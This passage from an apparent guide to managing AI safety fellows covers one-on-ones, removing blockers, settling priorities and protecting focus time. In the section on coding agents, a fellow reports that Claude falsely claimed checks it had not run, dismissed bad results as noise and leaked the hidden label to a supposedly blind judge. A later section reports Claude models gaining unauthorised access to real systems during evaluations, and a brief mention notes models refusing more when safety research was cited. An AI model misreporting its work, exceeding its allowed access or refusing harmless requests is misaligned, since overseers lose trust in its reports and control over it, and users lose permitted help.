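In *How to one-on-one*, a general management guide, Balter (2026) considers the status update the most common failure. The employee reads out a list of finished tasks, the manager nods, and they spend half an hour on what could have been a written comment. Research managers who write weekly reports are especially prone to this because they need the status to write the report. Three of the four questions in the Perez pilot can be answered with a list.

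Kim (2026) makes a related complaint in *One-on-ones aren't for you (the manager)*, arguing that the meeting exists for the employee, who can use it to get help, develop a career, complain or build trust, and that managers misuse it when they treat it as a way to pass on information. A compulsory check-in that mainly produces information for someone else fits poorly with this view. The obvious remedy is to have the fellow write a few lines on progress beforehand, so that the manager can read them in two minutes and start the meeting with whatever looks odd. The report has to stay that short because frequent written reports can also become a burden.

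A meeting template can also leave too little time for open discussion. Some ERA fellows wanted more open time in their weekly meetings for quick feedback and reflection, even though the sample agenda had a slot for it. Items near the end of an agenda tend to get whatever time is left, so a manager could put the open slot first every other week.

Balter's second failure is softening criticism until nobody is clear about what needs to change. Holmes admits to leaning this way, and says that challenging fellows' plans and conclusions comes less naturally than supporting them and takes conscious effort. A manager who offers only encouragement early in a project can send a fellow down an unfruitful path, such as a series of uninformative experiments. Supportive managers are a particularly bad match for fellows who hide problems, because both will leave the meeting pleased.

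Balter describes one-on-ones that keep getting cancelled because something came up, until the relationship suffers. ERA warns that new managers make a similar mistake when they try to fit managing in between their other commitments. In a ten-week fellowship, cancelling two weekly meetings in a row leaves three weeks between conversations, nearly a third of the programme. Managers are most likely to cancel in the weeks before a deadline that all the fellows share.

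Information can also flow only from the research manager to the mentor. One MATS mentor wished that their research manager had been more proactive in asking for the mentor's opinion of the fellows. Without that feedback, a manager may spend the weekly meeting helping a fellow do well at something the mentor no longer cares about. Five minutes with the mentor every week or two would probably prevent this.

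Some researchers don't need one-on-one meetings. An experienced fellow working alone in the winter programme got some useful ideas for the research plan but otherwise didn't think the meetings were a great use of either person's time. Managers could require the first few meetings and then let such researchers choose shorter or less frequent check-ins, which would lose little. But a fellow who is struggling may ask for the same thing, so the manager would have to judge whether the fellow needs more support.

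## Removing technical and administrative blockers

Managers learn about blockers in weekly conversations but give most of their help afterwards. MATS lists troubleshooting blockers and one-on-one coaching among the duties of a senior research manager.

Removing a blocker starts when the manager notices that a researcher is stuck. The manager then works out whether the cause is technical, administrative or personal, and decides who can remove it. If that person can't help or doesn't reply, the manager escalates to someone with more authority or skill. Finally, the manager checks that the researcher is making progress again.

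### One blocker from start to finish

Mara, the invented fellow whose probe did badly on medical statements, told her research manager Tom on Thursday that she didn't need any more compute. On Monday morning her training job stops a few seconds after it starts, with an error about a lost connection. She has just rewritten the code that loads the medical data, so she assumes she caused the error and sets aside the day to find the bug.

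Mara's written update for the day is "debugging data loading". Tom can't read the code, but he asks whether last week's geography script still runs. It fails in the same way, although she hasn't touched it, so the new code isn't the cause. Mara then checks her account with the company that rents her the machines and finds a balance of zero. She had left a machine running on Friday evening, and it used up her money over the weekend.

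Tom sends the person who administers compute accounts Mara's account name, the sum she needs and her Wednesday deadline. The money arrives before lunch. Tom crosses the problem off only once Mara has restarted the job and it is running, because the rewritten code could still have a fault.

Mara's problem looked technical but was administrative. It could also have been personal, since people sometimes keep polishing working code because they dread the result, and more compute won't help with that. Rocket and colleagues quote a fellow whose manager had them try introspection techniques to get themselves unstuck. In a 2026 post, *Advice for budding research managers/coaches after 6 months*, a MATS research manager counts as part of the job everything the fellow and mentor don't cover in their weekly half hour on the research, including conflicts between people and poor sleep.

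Research managers escalate blockers to different people depending on the problem. As a senior research manager, Holmes took questions about other research managers' fellows and mentors that those managers couldn't settle. At MATS, compute problems go to a specialist. According to *Compute Administrator (Berkeley)*, a MATS job advertisement from May 2026, the administrator sorts and resolves fellows' requests, tops up accounts, sends budget alerts and reviews special requests from mentors. Compute administrators also take turns being on call at weekends, typically once or twice a month, for urgent deadlines and platform failures.

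A mentor who doesn't answer is a harder blocker to escalate. *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* (Kane, 2026), a fellow's account of the January to March 2026 programme, describes MATS as a kind of broker between independent mentors and fellows, neither of whom are officially part of MATS. A research manager can remind a mentor, suggest a different meeting time or find the fellow another adviser, but probably can't instruct the mentor, whereas a researcher's line manager in a permanent team often can.

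### Why researchers report blockers late

If a blocker appears on Friday morning and the researcher saves it for Thursday's one-on-one, four working days pass before anyone else hears of it. Daily stand-ups or written updates shorten this delay, but only if the researcher recognises the problem and is willing to mention it.

Newcomers can have difficulty recognising a blocker. Before joining MATS, Kane had never used a GPU, the type of chip researchers rent to train and run models. Kane tried several ways of running experiments, thinking each one was fast until finding a better one. For a while, Kane ran experiments overnight to have results by morning. Then Kane noticed that two GPUs for eight hours and 32 GPUs for half an hour both use 16 GPU-hours, and that MATS was paying anyway. If a manager had asked about bottlenecks in those first weeks, Kane might honestly have said there were none.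 A manager who sees several fellows' projects could ask each fellow how long it takes to get from an idea to a result, and compare the answers.

Other researchers know they are stuck but expect to solve the problem soon. Someone who is debugging usually feels about an hour away from the answer, and can feel that way for two days. One remedy is to agree on a limit in advance, such as asking someone for help after half a day on the same error.

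Asking for help can also feel like imposing on people. MATS has a form for almost any practical request, from swapping a monitor to fixing a leak. Kane often felt that using the operations team's help so much was abusing it, even though staff had promised to say if a request went too far. MATS often made changes within six hours of receiving feedback, which made Kane more willing to give it. A slow response to a small request probably makes people less willing to make a larger one.

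Permanent staff have a further reason to delay reporting a problem if the manager they would tell also judges their performance. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, advertised in 2026 for a research manager in San Francisco who would both step in when researchers get stuck and make clear who is delivering and who needs support. The center also wanted the manager to catch slipping work and correct it, which suggests that it doesn't expect researchers to report everything themselves.

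### What two days of waiting cost

Suppose Mara had spent Monday and Tuesday looking for a fault in her code. The comparison with an hour of Tom's time needs a few assumptions:

- Mara's time costs $30 an hour, the stipend rate for MATS fellows in winter 2023-24, and she works eight hours a day. Two days cost $480.
- Tom earns $145,000 a year, the top of CBAI's advertised range, and works 2,080 hours a year. His hour costs about $70.
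- If Tom succeeds, Mara loses no time at all.

On these figures, Tom's hour is worth spending only if it saves Mara at least a little over two hours. That depends on how likely he is to solve the problem and how much of the two days she would otherwise lose, since she could read or write while she waits.

| Time Mara would lose over the two days | Saving if Tom always succeeds | Average saving if he succeeds one time in three |
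|---|---|---|
| All 16 hours | $480 | $160 |
| 8 hours | $240 | $80 |
| 4 hours | $120 | $40 |

Tom's hour costs more than it saves only in the bottom right-hand corner, where Mara has plenty of other useful work and Tom probably can't fix the problem. In that case, he should pass the problem to a specialist. The MATS compute administrator's time costs up to $96 an hour, more than Tom's, but a specialist at that rate who solves the problem in 15 minutes costs $24.

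The stipend is a poor measure of what the research is worth. MATS and its funding partner lowered it from $40 to $30 an hour after a survey found that the average former fellow would have joined the programme for $13.50. If an hour of a fellow's research is worth more than the stipend, every figure in the table is too low. Two lost days are also 4% of a ten-week programme, and a fellow can't make them up after it ends.

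The other limit is the manager's time. If a manager with twelve fellows spent an extra hour on a blocker for each of them in one week, that would add 12 hours to the 18 that meetings and follow-up already take. A manager that busy should do the quickest things first, such as finding the right person to help and helping the fellow choose other work in the meantime.

A fellow can realistically wait two days for a mentor to answer a question. In the winter 2023-24 programme, a mentoring team from New York University told applicants to expect replies on Slack within about 48 hours. If the mentor asks for clarification, the fellow may wait two more days for an answer. A research manager can prevent the second wait, even without knowing the answer, by spending ten minutes making sure that the question includes the error, the attempts so far and the decision that depends on the answer.

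### Technical blockers

Some research managers help with the code themselves, as CBAI expects of its managers. At the Center for AI Safety, the manager is a senior researcher who has seen the same failures before, diagnoses problems in experiments and proposes a way forward. At MATS, according to Holmes, other research managers may step in with engineering support or code review, so a fellow whose own manager can't program may still get help. The help can be quite basic. One fellow in the winter programme was grateful to a manager for setting up their cloud computing.

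When fellows lack compute, the problem is often money, and they may underestimate how much they can ask for. Kane had assumed that a salary would be enough to pay for this sort of research privately, but came to think that it largely wouldn't. In early 2026, MATS budgeted $1,000 per fellow per week and planned to double that for its next programme. Kane and a teammate requested another $3,000. A few fellows who trained models by reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, spent upwards of $40,000 in three months, more than three times the standard allowance. A manager who knows these figures can tell fellows early on that asking for more is normal. If several fellows want the same machines, the manager has to decide whose work takes priority.

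Researchers who have money for compute can still struggle to get GPUs. Kane rented from a company that required the GPUs to be in the same data centre as Kane's stored data, and that centre sometimes had too few free. Kane later moved to a competitor that charges about 50% more but takes almost no time to manage, and now recommends starting there. A research manager who has heard this from one fellow can tell the next one in the first week.

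When nobody on the team knows a method, the manager finds someone who does. The MATS Slack workspace includes many authors of AI safety papers, and Kane was surprised when a paper's authors weren't there. Kane also avoided pursuing two ideas because other fellows mentioned over dinner that someone else was already working on them. Quiet or remote fellows miss these conversations, but a research manager can partly make up for that by asking around. One winter fellow whose mentor was barely involved in the project got enough guidance from another fellow and their research manager.

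Besides making introductions, managers without deep technical skill can ask when the code last worked and what has changed since, as Tom did. They can also ask whether the project needs the failing step at all, or whether a smaller model or a tenth of the data would be enough to answer the same question. These questions help less when the problem is in the researcher's reasoning. CBAI looks for managers who can "identify blockers in someone's thinking" and tell a solid plan from a vague one, and who have done substantial analytical work themselves.

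### Administrative blockers

Holmes describes this part of the job as acting as an interface between MATS and its fellows. Fellows bring problems to their research manager, so they don't have to learn who handles what.

A manager in this position also sees which problems keep coming back. If five fellows in a row get the same claim form wrong, the form needs rewriting. Besides helping individual fellows, Holmes set up a catering system in London, worked with the shared office that housed the fellows, drafted internal policies and improved the way MATS collected references. Holmes found this work less rewarding than working with fellows but thought some of the projects might have done more good.

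Fellows often hesitate to ask for help, so programmes do well to remove predictable blockers before anyone reports them. Pivotal's fellowship announcement, *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, offers £2,000 towards accommodation, help with travel, a compute budget of at least £2,500, and a desk with lunch and dinner. MATS also paid for delivered meals, though Kane would have chosen to cook more cheaply. Kane advises fellows to request access to several compute services in the first week, with about $100 on each, so they can try them all before they need one.

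Accounts can also lapse. The Center for AI Safety runs a computing cluster for outside researchers, though people on training programmes typically get only part of it. The center's *New Project Approval Form* requires the researcher in charge of each project to send an update after each of three big machine learning conference deadlines to keep access. That researcher is likely to be tired and behind on other work in the week after a deadline, so the manager can prevent a lapse by putting the update dates in their own calendar.

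Kane's impression is that American fellows generally stay in Berkeley for the extension phase and most others go to London, largely because of visas. A research manager can't speed up a visa but should ask about it early, while there is still time to arrange a desk, housing and a meeting time that suits a mentor eight time zones away.

New organisations have nobody to pass these problems to. A founder with a research background often ends up doing the administration, which leaves less time for research, and tends to put off dull decisions, such as who may approve spending, until a funder or a new employee requires a decision. *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* (2026) describes a member who joined to help with a funding application to the UK's AI Security Institute and took on more responsibilities as the number of tasks grew. After winning that grant, the team still had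 to apply to another funder for additional compute.

Research managers can get outside help with administrative work. *I started an AI safety research org and think these 7 things* describes how its founder got support from BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that trains people in AI safety, and through it met Impact Ops, which runs operations for other nonprofits. Impact Ops handled contracts, grant administration and fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity holds the money for a project that isn't yet a legal entity. The founder recommends getting help with legal matters in general. A research manager in a team of four should probably do the same rather than try to become an expert on employment contracts.

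### What coding agents have changed

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on their own, have made some technical blockers much rarer. Kane used Anthropic's Claude Code for all coding in early 2026 and found it very good at quickly writing working code. The MATS manager who wrote the advice post dislikes infrastructure work and thinks Claude Code is almost good enough to make ignoring it possible. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, by a safety researcher, argues that people testing their ideas waste a huge amount of thought on tasks that moderately capable agents could do.

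The remaining difficulties are harder for a manager to notice because the code runs. METR (2025) tested early-2025 agents on 18 real tasks from two large software projects and found that they often wrote correct code that wasn't usable as it stood because of poor test coverage, formatting or quality. Untidy code does little harm in an experiment that a researcher will run only once.

Kane's complaints are more serious. Claude tended to dismiss unfavourable results as noise and to report thorough checks that it hadn't done. When asked to have a second agent judge a dataset without knowing what behaviour it contained, Claude often put the name of the behaviour in the file name. When Kane ran four substantial experiments at once, all of them had critical logical flaws because Kane couldn't keep track of them well enough to supervise Claude, so Kane settled on two. Kane expected these details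 to become outdated very quickly, so a manager should treat them as things to ask about, not as fixed limits.

Agents also repeat mistakes. *Automating AI Safety* reports that agents consistently struggled with NNsight, a software library for examining the inside of models, even when they had working examples. It proposes written guides based on the errors agents make. People repeat mistakes too, and Kane mildly regretted not keeping a log of Kane's own. A research manager is well placed to collect such notes from a group of fellows, since two people who use the same library will probably run into the same problem.

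If agents take over the coding, researchers will more often be stuck on questions that only an experienced person can answer. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that the main bottleneck is now turning vague worries about AI into precise questions and deciding which ones matter, and that this is unlikely to change within 18 months. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and according to *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, the interviews confirmed the shortage of people who can supervise and showed that automation is making it worse. These are informed opinions, and neither source measured how researchers spend their time. If they are right, it will become more useful for a manager to get a researcher ten minutes with the right senior colleague, and less useful to help with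 code.

### Security rules and access to models

Safety researchers sometimes need to do things that security rules exist to prevent, such as asking a model for dangerous instructions to see whether it refuses. The AI Security Institute and safety teams at AI companies, which probably work under the strictest rules, seem to have published nothing about how long approvals take or how often they delay research.

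At MATS, the compute administrator both solves problems and enforces the rules. The job includes limiting each person's access according to their role, managing API keys (the passwords that let a program use a company's model), closing accounts when fellows leave and auditing security settings. Combining these duties helps because a fellow with an access problem can ask someone who knows the rule and has the authority to change the setting.

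*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outsiders who test its models, and that companies often block safety research through restrictive terms of service or by suspending researchers. *Saying "for AI safety research" made models refuse more* describes a small experiment in which a researcher asked four models from Anthropic and Google for harmless rewordings of 100 requests. Some models refused more often when the prompt mentioned safety research. The models are old now, but a manager with no technical knowledge could still suggest trying a prompt without mentioning safety research.

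Account blocks are more serious. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers who use GPT-5, explains that OpenAI blocks an individual user's identifier after a clear policy violation and can't currently unblock it. A fellow who tests harmful prompts through an ordinary account could therefore lose access halfway through a project, and escalating the problem wouldn't restore it. The manager has to ask before the experiment starts which prompts the fellow plans to send and to which company. If the prompts could lead to a block, the fellow can ask the company for permission first or use a model that runs on the programme's own machines.

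## Setting priorities and settling conflicts between them

A priority conflict arises when two or more claims compete for the same person, time or computing budget and cannot all be met. For example, two fellows may need the same 16 GPUs this week when the budget covers only one of their jobs. A manager can remove most blockers by finding the right help, but in a priority conflict someone has to choose, unless there is a workaround such as running one job over the weekend.

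Research managers often have no authority to make the choice. The MATS manager who wrote *Advice for budding research managers/coaches after 6 months* prefers the title "research coach" for the usual MATS job, because the work consists of supporting individual participants. A coach can show a fellow that a choice exists and what each option costs, but the decision about the research belongs to the research lead, meaning the mentor in a fellowship and usually the team lead in a permanent team. AI safety organizations seem to have published no rules for who settles which conflict, but the roles suggest a division like this one:

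| Conflict | Research manager can decide | Research lead must decide | Written record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two projects need the same researcher | Order of tasks for the next week or two | Which project to pause or drop | Ranked list, with the date the paused project resumes |
| Two senior people give different instructions | What the researcher does until they agree | Which instruction stands | Message to both, where the whole project can read it |
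| A paper deadline competes with a more important question | When to make the decision, and which cosmetic work to cut | Whether to submit | Project plan with a dated condition |
| Collaborators dispute ownership or authorship | Who finishes each leftover task | Who leads the work, and the order of authors | Task list with one owner each, and an author order agreed early |

### Two projects and one researcher

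Ines, a hypothetical researcher at a permanent institute, has two projects that each need four weeks of her full attention. Her manager notices that she has been switching between them every week, mostly because a collaborator on each one writes to ask how it is going.

| Ines's schedule | Project A ends | Project B ends |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | week 4 | week 8 |
| Alternate weeks | week 7 | week 8 |
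| Half of every day on each | week 8 | week 8 |

Alternating between the projects delays project A by three or four weeks and doesn't finish project B any sooner. If Ines also loses half a day finding her place each time she changes project, the seven changes in the weekly schedule take up three and a half days, and project B slips to the Thursday of week 9. Finishing one project first also protects her against surprises. If the institute needs her elsewhere after week 5, she leaves behind one finished project and another a quarter done, instead of two unfinished ones.

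The order matters more when the projects differ in length or urgency. Suppose project A takes *a* weeks and each week of delay to it does *x* harm, in whatever unit the team cares about, while project B takes *b* weeks and each week of delay does *y* harm. Doing A first delays B by *a* weeks, which does *a* × *y* harm, while doing B first does *b* × *x*. A should go first if *x*/*a* is larger than *y*/*b*. When both are equally urgent, the shorter project goes first. A six-week project should go ahead of a two-week one only if a week's delay to it does more than three times as much harm. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but a research lead can usually say whether one project is three times as urgent as another.

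Alternating between projects still makes sense when one is waiting for results. Suppose project A needs a week of preparation, two weeks in which hired annotators label the data, and a week of analysis. Ines can work on project B during the two weeks of labelling. Project A still ends in week 4, and project B ends in week 6 instead of week 8. The same applies to long training runs and to drafts out for comments. Ines has to go back to project A as soon as the labels arrive, or the gain disappears.

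Trying several projects also makes sense at the start, when nobody knows which of them will work. Aether, a small independent research group, carried many ideas into its first round of experiments, hoping to learn which were tractable. In *How we spent our first two weeks as an independent AI safety research group*, its members conclude that they probably kept too many projects going for too long and ran too few experiments to learn quickly. They also warn that a group can start direct work too soon and choose a project badly, and they are unsure what the right balance is. A manager could help by deciding in advance when the trial period will end.

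Managers can filter ideas with less work before any experiments begin. GovAI has often had new fellows write out at least five research ideas and rate each one for fit, importance, excitement and tractability. The ratings are rough, but a fellow who has written down five ideas is less likely to spend three months on the first one that came to mind.

Ines's manager can decide the order of her tasks for the next two weeks without asking anyone. Pausing a project for a month lets down a collaborator and changes what the institute produces, so the research lead should make that decision using the schedules above. The collaborator on the paused project should see the decision too, or they will keep emailing Ines.

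### Two senior people with different instructions

Mara's mentor wants a short paper on why her probe fails on medical statements. A senior researcher who supplied some of her data asks her to test the probe on ten more subjects. Mara likes them both and may need references from both, so she agrees to both requests and now has two projects without anyone having decided that she should.

Tom, Mara's research manager, should first find out whether her mentor and the senior researcher really disagree, since the senior researcher may not know about the mentor's plan or the poor medical result. If they still disagree once they have the same facts, Tom can write down both requests, how many weeks Mara thinks each would take, and what she would have to drop. He should then bring them both into one conversation, because carrying messages between two people who each take two days to reply could use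 up a week of a ten-week fellowship.

In a permanent team, the research lead can usually settle a conflict over priorities. A fellowship with independent mentors may have nobody with the authority to overrule them on research, so two mentors who share a fellow should agree before the project starts which of them has the final say. Larger groups could vote, or let the person who knows most about the question decide after hearing the others. Any of these works better than choosing a procedure during the argument, when each side will favour whichever one lets it win.

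Meanwhile Tom can decide what Mara does next. Both plans need reliable medical labels, so she can check more of those without taking sides.

The research manager is sometimes part of the conflict, as in the ERA case, where the manager and fellow had different ambitions for a project. The manager should defer to the mentor on research content. A manager who thinks the mentor's plan won't fit into the remaining weeks should tell the mentor directly, because quietly encouraging the fellow to do less leaves the fellow to explain the missing work.

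### A deadline and a more important question

Papers with deadlines tend to take priority by default. The date is fixed, co-authors have planned around it, and a junior researcher may need the publication to get a job. A more important question usually has no deadline. If a small share of projects produces most of the value in research, as many people in the field believe, a research lead should sometimes drop a minor paper to make a better attempt at something more important. The lead should make that choice openly, partly because much of the harm falls on the junior researcher.

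The rule for ordering Ines's projects needs to change here, because a paper that misses its deadline by even one day may have to wait months for the next suitable conference. If the paper needs two more weeks and the deadline is three weeks away, the researcher should generally finish it before starting on the important question. If it needs five weeks, the researcher will either miss the deadline or submit something half-done, and may as well start on the question now.

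People tend to underestimate how long their work will take (the planning fallacy), so the difficult cases are those where the paper seems to need about as much time as is left. A manager can get a better estimate by asking people who wrote similar papers how long the last stage took them. The manager also has to welcome bad news. *What makes for good research managers, mentors, and leaders* criticises managers who reward researchers for reporting that everything is going exactly to plan, whether or not it is. Researchers with such a manager tend not to mention that a paper is late until the final week.

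A detailed plan can show early that a project is short of time. Ben Kuhn (2025), in *How I've run major projects*, describes a sprint at Anthropic, where he now works, to release a new implementation of a model. The team listed all the work it thought the launch needed and saw three months ahead that time would be very tight. Another team lent them someone who sped the project up a fair amount. But they had massively underestimated a few components, so the end was still a crunch. Kuhn blames inexperience with that kind of estimate, not having the nerve to add enough slack, and not checking progress against the plan often enough. He thinks large projects commonly go wrong because people start worrying too late.

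The plan for a paper should include a condition with a date, such as "if the medical probe has no clear result by 3 March, we skip this conference". The manager can set the date and cut work that doesn't affect the argument, such as an extra figure or an optional appendix. The research lead decides whether to drop an experiment that supports the main claim, since that changes which conclusions the paper can support.

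Researchers can avoid some of these conflicts by choosing the audience and outlet at the start. They will then know the deadline in advance and won't have to turn a conference paper into a policy brief afterwards. Rewriting a piece in another style can take 20 hours.

### Who owns the work and who gets the credit

Ownership is responsibility for getting a task finished, and authorship is public credit for the result. Disputes about either often begin because nobody decided who owned each task. For example, two people may clean the same dataset, nobody may check the numbers in the final table, and each co-author may assume another has registered the paper for the conference.

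The usual remedy for unclear ownership is to name one owner for every task. Anthropic and many other technology companies call this person the "directly responsible individual", or DRI. Others can help, but the owner has to notice if the task isn't getting done. Larger projects sometimes use MOCHA, which distinguishes the manager who assigns a task, its owner, the consultants who offer expertise, the helpers who do parts of it and the approver who signs it off. A research manager can normally assign owners to leftover tasks without consulting anyone. When two people each believe they are leading the central experiment, the research lead has to choose between them, because the choice also decides who directs the work from then on.

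Authorship is harder to settle because, in machine learning, the first-named author usually gets most of the credit. LASR Labs, a 13-week programme in London, puts participants in teams of three or four to write one academic-style paper. An experienced researcher supervises each team, and programme staff provide management. Only one participant per team can be sole first author, though all of them are likely to be looking for jobs soon afterwards.

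Two fellows may both have a decent claim to be first author. Suppose Jonas had the idea and ran the first experiments, which failed, and Wen rewrote the code and produced every result in the paper. A dated list of who owned which task would prevent an argument about who did what, but the mentor would still have to judge how much the idea is worth compared with the working code. The mentor might make them joint first authors or let one of them lead a follow-up paper.

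Authorship order is much easier to discuss in the first week, before there are results to fight over. The team can write down a provisional order and what would change it, for example a rule that whoever runs the main experiments is first author. Had Jonas's team done this, he would have known what he was giving up when he handed over the code.

In authorship disputes, research managers should help record who contributed what but leave the decision to others. They may not know the work well enough to weigh contributions, and some, like those at CBAI, may be co-authors themselves. A mentor whose own place on the paper is in dispute isn't neutral either, and should ask someone outside the project to decide. It also makes sense to give dull work, such as checking references, to someone whose name will be on the paper, because a helper who will get no recognition has little reason to do it carefully.

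### Ranked lists, plans and the authority to change them

Researchers usually set weekly goals in their one-on-ones. These goals help them decide what to do next, but not what to drop when the week goes badly. A ranked list helps them decide what to drop, provided each item has its own rank.

For most large projects, Kuhn kept a ranked list of the questions he most needed to answer, and resolving them more or less became the project's priorities. He explains why with the example of a project to start a training run. Anthropic's team tested newly delivered chips and found one aspect of their performance unexpectedly poor, so the computing supplier put a large group on the problem. That group spent time on the wrong improvements because Anthropic had given it an outdated benchmark. Most of the delay came from moving information between the two companies. Kuhn spoke to his counterpart at the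 supplier every day at 9 a.m. and 6 p.m.

During crises like this he reviewed the priorities several times a day, but often changed nothing. Moving people too often is disruptive, so he prefers people to work on the top few questions in parallel. If two people are on question 1 and two on question 3, and question 3 becomes the most urgent, nobody has to switch. When a crisis project has more top priorities than the current group can cover, he takes it as a sign that the project needs more people.

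Kuhn also wrote a starter kit for colleagues who are running a project for the first time:

- one document with the goal, who is working on what, a ranked work list, and intermediate goals with target dates;
- a 30-minute weekly meeting for everyone on the project, in which the person in charge reviews the past week and sets goals for the next;
- a short weekly update for outsiders, which takes 15 to 30 minutes to write and reports what the team achieved or learned, leaving out what it merely worked on;
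- discussion in a shared channel, with no private messages.

For a team of four, the meeting and the update take at most two and a half of the team's 160 weekly working hours, or about 1.6%. Kuhn finds many research projects hard to plan more than a couple of weeks ahead, so he suggests giving later milestones as probabilities or dropping them. He also suggests delegating a goal, such as getting identical evaluation results from two implementations of a model, instead of a ten-step checklist. Someone who knows the goal can abandon a step that turns out to be useless.

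The shared channel is especially important for priority conflicts because a research lead who changes the order of work in a private message to one person leaves everyone else working to the old order. Disputes over authorship or performance may need privacy, and Kuhn recommends a private channel for confidential matters.

Kuhn had enough technical knowledge, and enough trust within the company, to make most priority decisions himself. He thinks that when a project really has to go well, it is usually a mistake to save the decision-makers' time by giving the job to a project manager with less of either. That arrangement looks a lot like fellowship research management. A manager without authority has to take each question to someone else and wait for an answer.

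His argument is strongest for the projects he had in mind. In crises he spent six or more hours a day on coordination, or at least 30 hours a week, while Holmes spends about an hour and a half a week on each fellow. A fellow working alone doesn't need 30 hours of coordination, and mentors are scarce. The account also comes from one manager, describing projects he was proud of, mostly engineering under pressure. It still suggests an easy improvement for fellowships. In the first week, a mentor could tell the research manager which choices the manager may make alone, such as postponing any task for up to a week, so that fewer questions have to wait for the next mentor meeting.

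### When the research lead also runs the programme

On a new team, one person may be both research lead and programme manager. Arcadia Impact, a London nonprofit, built an alignment team of eight in early 2026 that works closely with the AI Security Institute's alignment team. It has three main projects: explaining the motives behind a model's behaviour, testing whether debates between AI systems help people supervise them, and automating parts of alignment research. *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team*, published that June by Andrew Draganov and Arcadia's co-director, Erin Robertson, describes Draganov as holding both roles.

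When one person holds both roles, a researcher torn between two projects can get an answer in one conversation, but the lead has to weigh competing priorities in their own week. Draganov had to hire a group of researchers at about the same time, and writes that he wasted a lot of time chasing leads of varying usefulness and often couldn't tell which networking was worth it. His team also paid 50 applicants about $200 each to spend four hours writing a research proposal, and graded the proposals anonymously. In hindsight, he thinks those tests and the references alone would have measured research ability about as well as the whole process did, with interviews useful mainly for judging fit.

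The test required a kind of priority-setting, since applicants had to explain a gap in current AI safety research, describe how they would approach it and say how they would get the findings to people. These requirements probably select researchers who can choose their own next step, which matters when the lead is busy with grants. They may also produce a team of people with strong views on what to do next, so the lead still needs a way to settle disagreements.

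Robertson planned the team's culture before anyone joined, partly on the model of LASR Labs, which she had helped to run for several years. The post doesn't claim that the culture is good, since the team had only just started. Planning it early makes sense for the same reason that co-authors should discuss the order of names early. Robertson was also due to move full time to the funder Coefficient Giving at the end of June, and agreements that only she remembered would not last long after she left.

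By then Arcadia was advertising for an Alignment Programme Manager, a senior generalist who would help build and run the team. *What new AI safety orgs get wrong about operations* recommends a similar hire, arguing that all coordination otherwise passes through a founder who is also doing research. Its author works in operations and so has an interest in that conclusion, but Arcadia reached much the same one. A lead who hires such a person should still decide which research question comes first, and hand over the schedule, the list of who owns each task, and the record-keeping.

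### Decisions from above the team

Some priority conflicts are too large for any team to settle. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes an effort that began in early April, when the company's security team concluded that exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic prioritised security over other work, including research where necessary. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, rotated some researchers from model training to safeguards and security, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Separately, after disclosing in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations, the company stopped using higher-risk reinforcement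 learning tasks on unreleased models for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, though some tasks still needed manual review or a newer version of the monitoring system. A manager on an affected team can't reverse such a decision, but can find out the exit criteria, tell collaborators which work has stopped, and have each researcher record where the experiment stood and which runs worked, because few people remember such details after two months away.

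## Protecting researchers' focus time

Focus time is working time free of meetings and interruptions, in stretches long enough for demanding work. Research managers can protect it, but their one-on-ones, stand-ups and group events also use it up.

### The maker's and the manager's schedule

Paul Graham, a programmer who co-founded the startup investor Y Combinator, thinks programmers dislike meetings so much because meetings disrupt their work more than other people's (*Maker's Schedule, Manager's Schedule*, 2009). Managers divide the day into hours and by default switch tasks every hour, so a meeting just fills an empty slot. People who make things, such as programmers and writers, prefer to work in units of at least half a day, because an hour is barely enough to get started. One meeting in the middle of an afternoon leaves two pieces that are both too short for anything hard. The maker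 also has to remember to go, and someone who knows the afternoon will be broken up is slightly less likely to start something ambitious in the morning.

The manager's schedule and the maker's schedule each work fine on their own. Problems start when someone on the manager's schedule books time with someone on the maker's schedule, and the person booking usually has more power. A research manager with twelve fellows plans the day by the hour, so a half-hour meeting at 3 p.m. looks to them like an equally small interruption for both people.

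Take Ines, the invented researcher with two projects. She works from 9 to 1 and from 2 to 6, which gives her ten half-days of four hours. Every week she has an hour-long project meeting, an hour-long reading group, an hour-long seminar, a half-hour one-on-one and a half-hour call with a collaborator. Her manager could arrange them in either of these ways:

| Day | Scattered | Batched |
|---|---|---|
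| Monday | Project meeting, 10:30–11:30 | None |
| Tuesday | One-on-one, 3:30–4:00 | One-on-one, call and project meeting, 4:00–6:00 |
| Wednesday | Reading group, 11:00–12:00 | None |
| Thursday | Seminar, 3:00–4:00 | Reading group and seminar, 4:00–6:00 |
| Friday | Call, 11:00–11:30 | None |

The meetings take four hours in both weeks and leave 36 hours for everything else. But the scattered week has five unbroken half-days and the batched week has eight. How much that matters depends on how long a stretch Ines needs for demanding work:

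| Shortest useful stretch | Useful hours, scattered | Useful hours, batched |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 20 | 32 |
| 2 hours | 28 | 36 |
| 90 minutes | 34 | 36 |

If Graham is right about half-days, moving the meetings gains Ines 12 hours a week, three times the length of the meetings. If she can get going in 90 minutes, she gains two hours. Graham was writing from his own experience and didn't measure anything, so a manager should ask each researcher which row applies to them. The answer probably also depends on the task, since someone working out why two results contradict each other needs longer than someone tidying a figure.

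### Quiet time in a software team

*The Time Famine* (Perlow, 1999) describes nine months with a 17-person software group that tried to protect its time by agreement. The group was part of a large company and was developing a colour laser printer in nine months, when the company's products typically took three to five years. Perlow was on site about four days a week and had the group's twelve engineers keep logs on randomly chosen days, wearing a watch that beeped every hour as a reminder.

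In the 35 logs, the engineers spent close to 60% of their time working alone and just over 30% with other people. Three quarters of the uninterrupted stretches of time alone lasted an hour or less, and most of those lasted half an hour or less. One engineer, Andy, was at work for more than 12 hours on a Wednesday in November. Before 4:50 p.m., his longest stretch of individual work was 25 minutes. Then the interruptions stopped and he worked for nearly three and a half hours.

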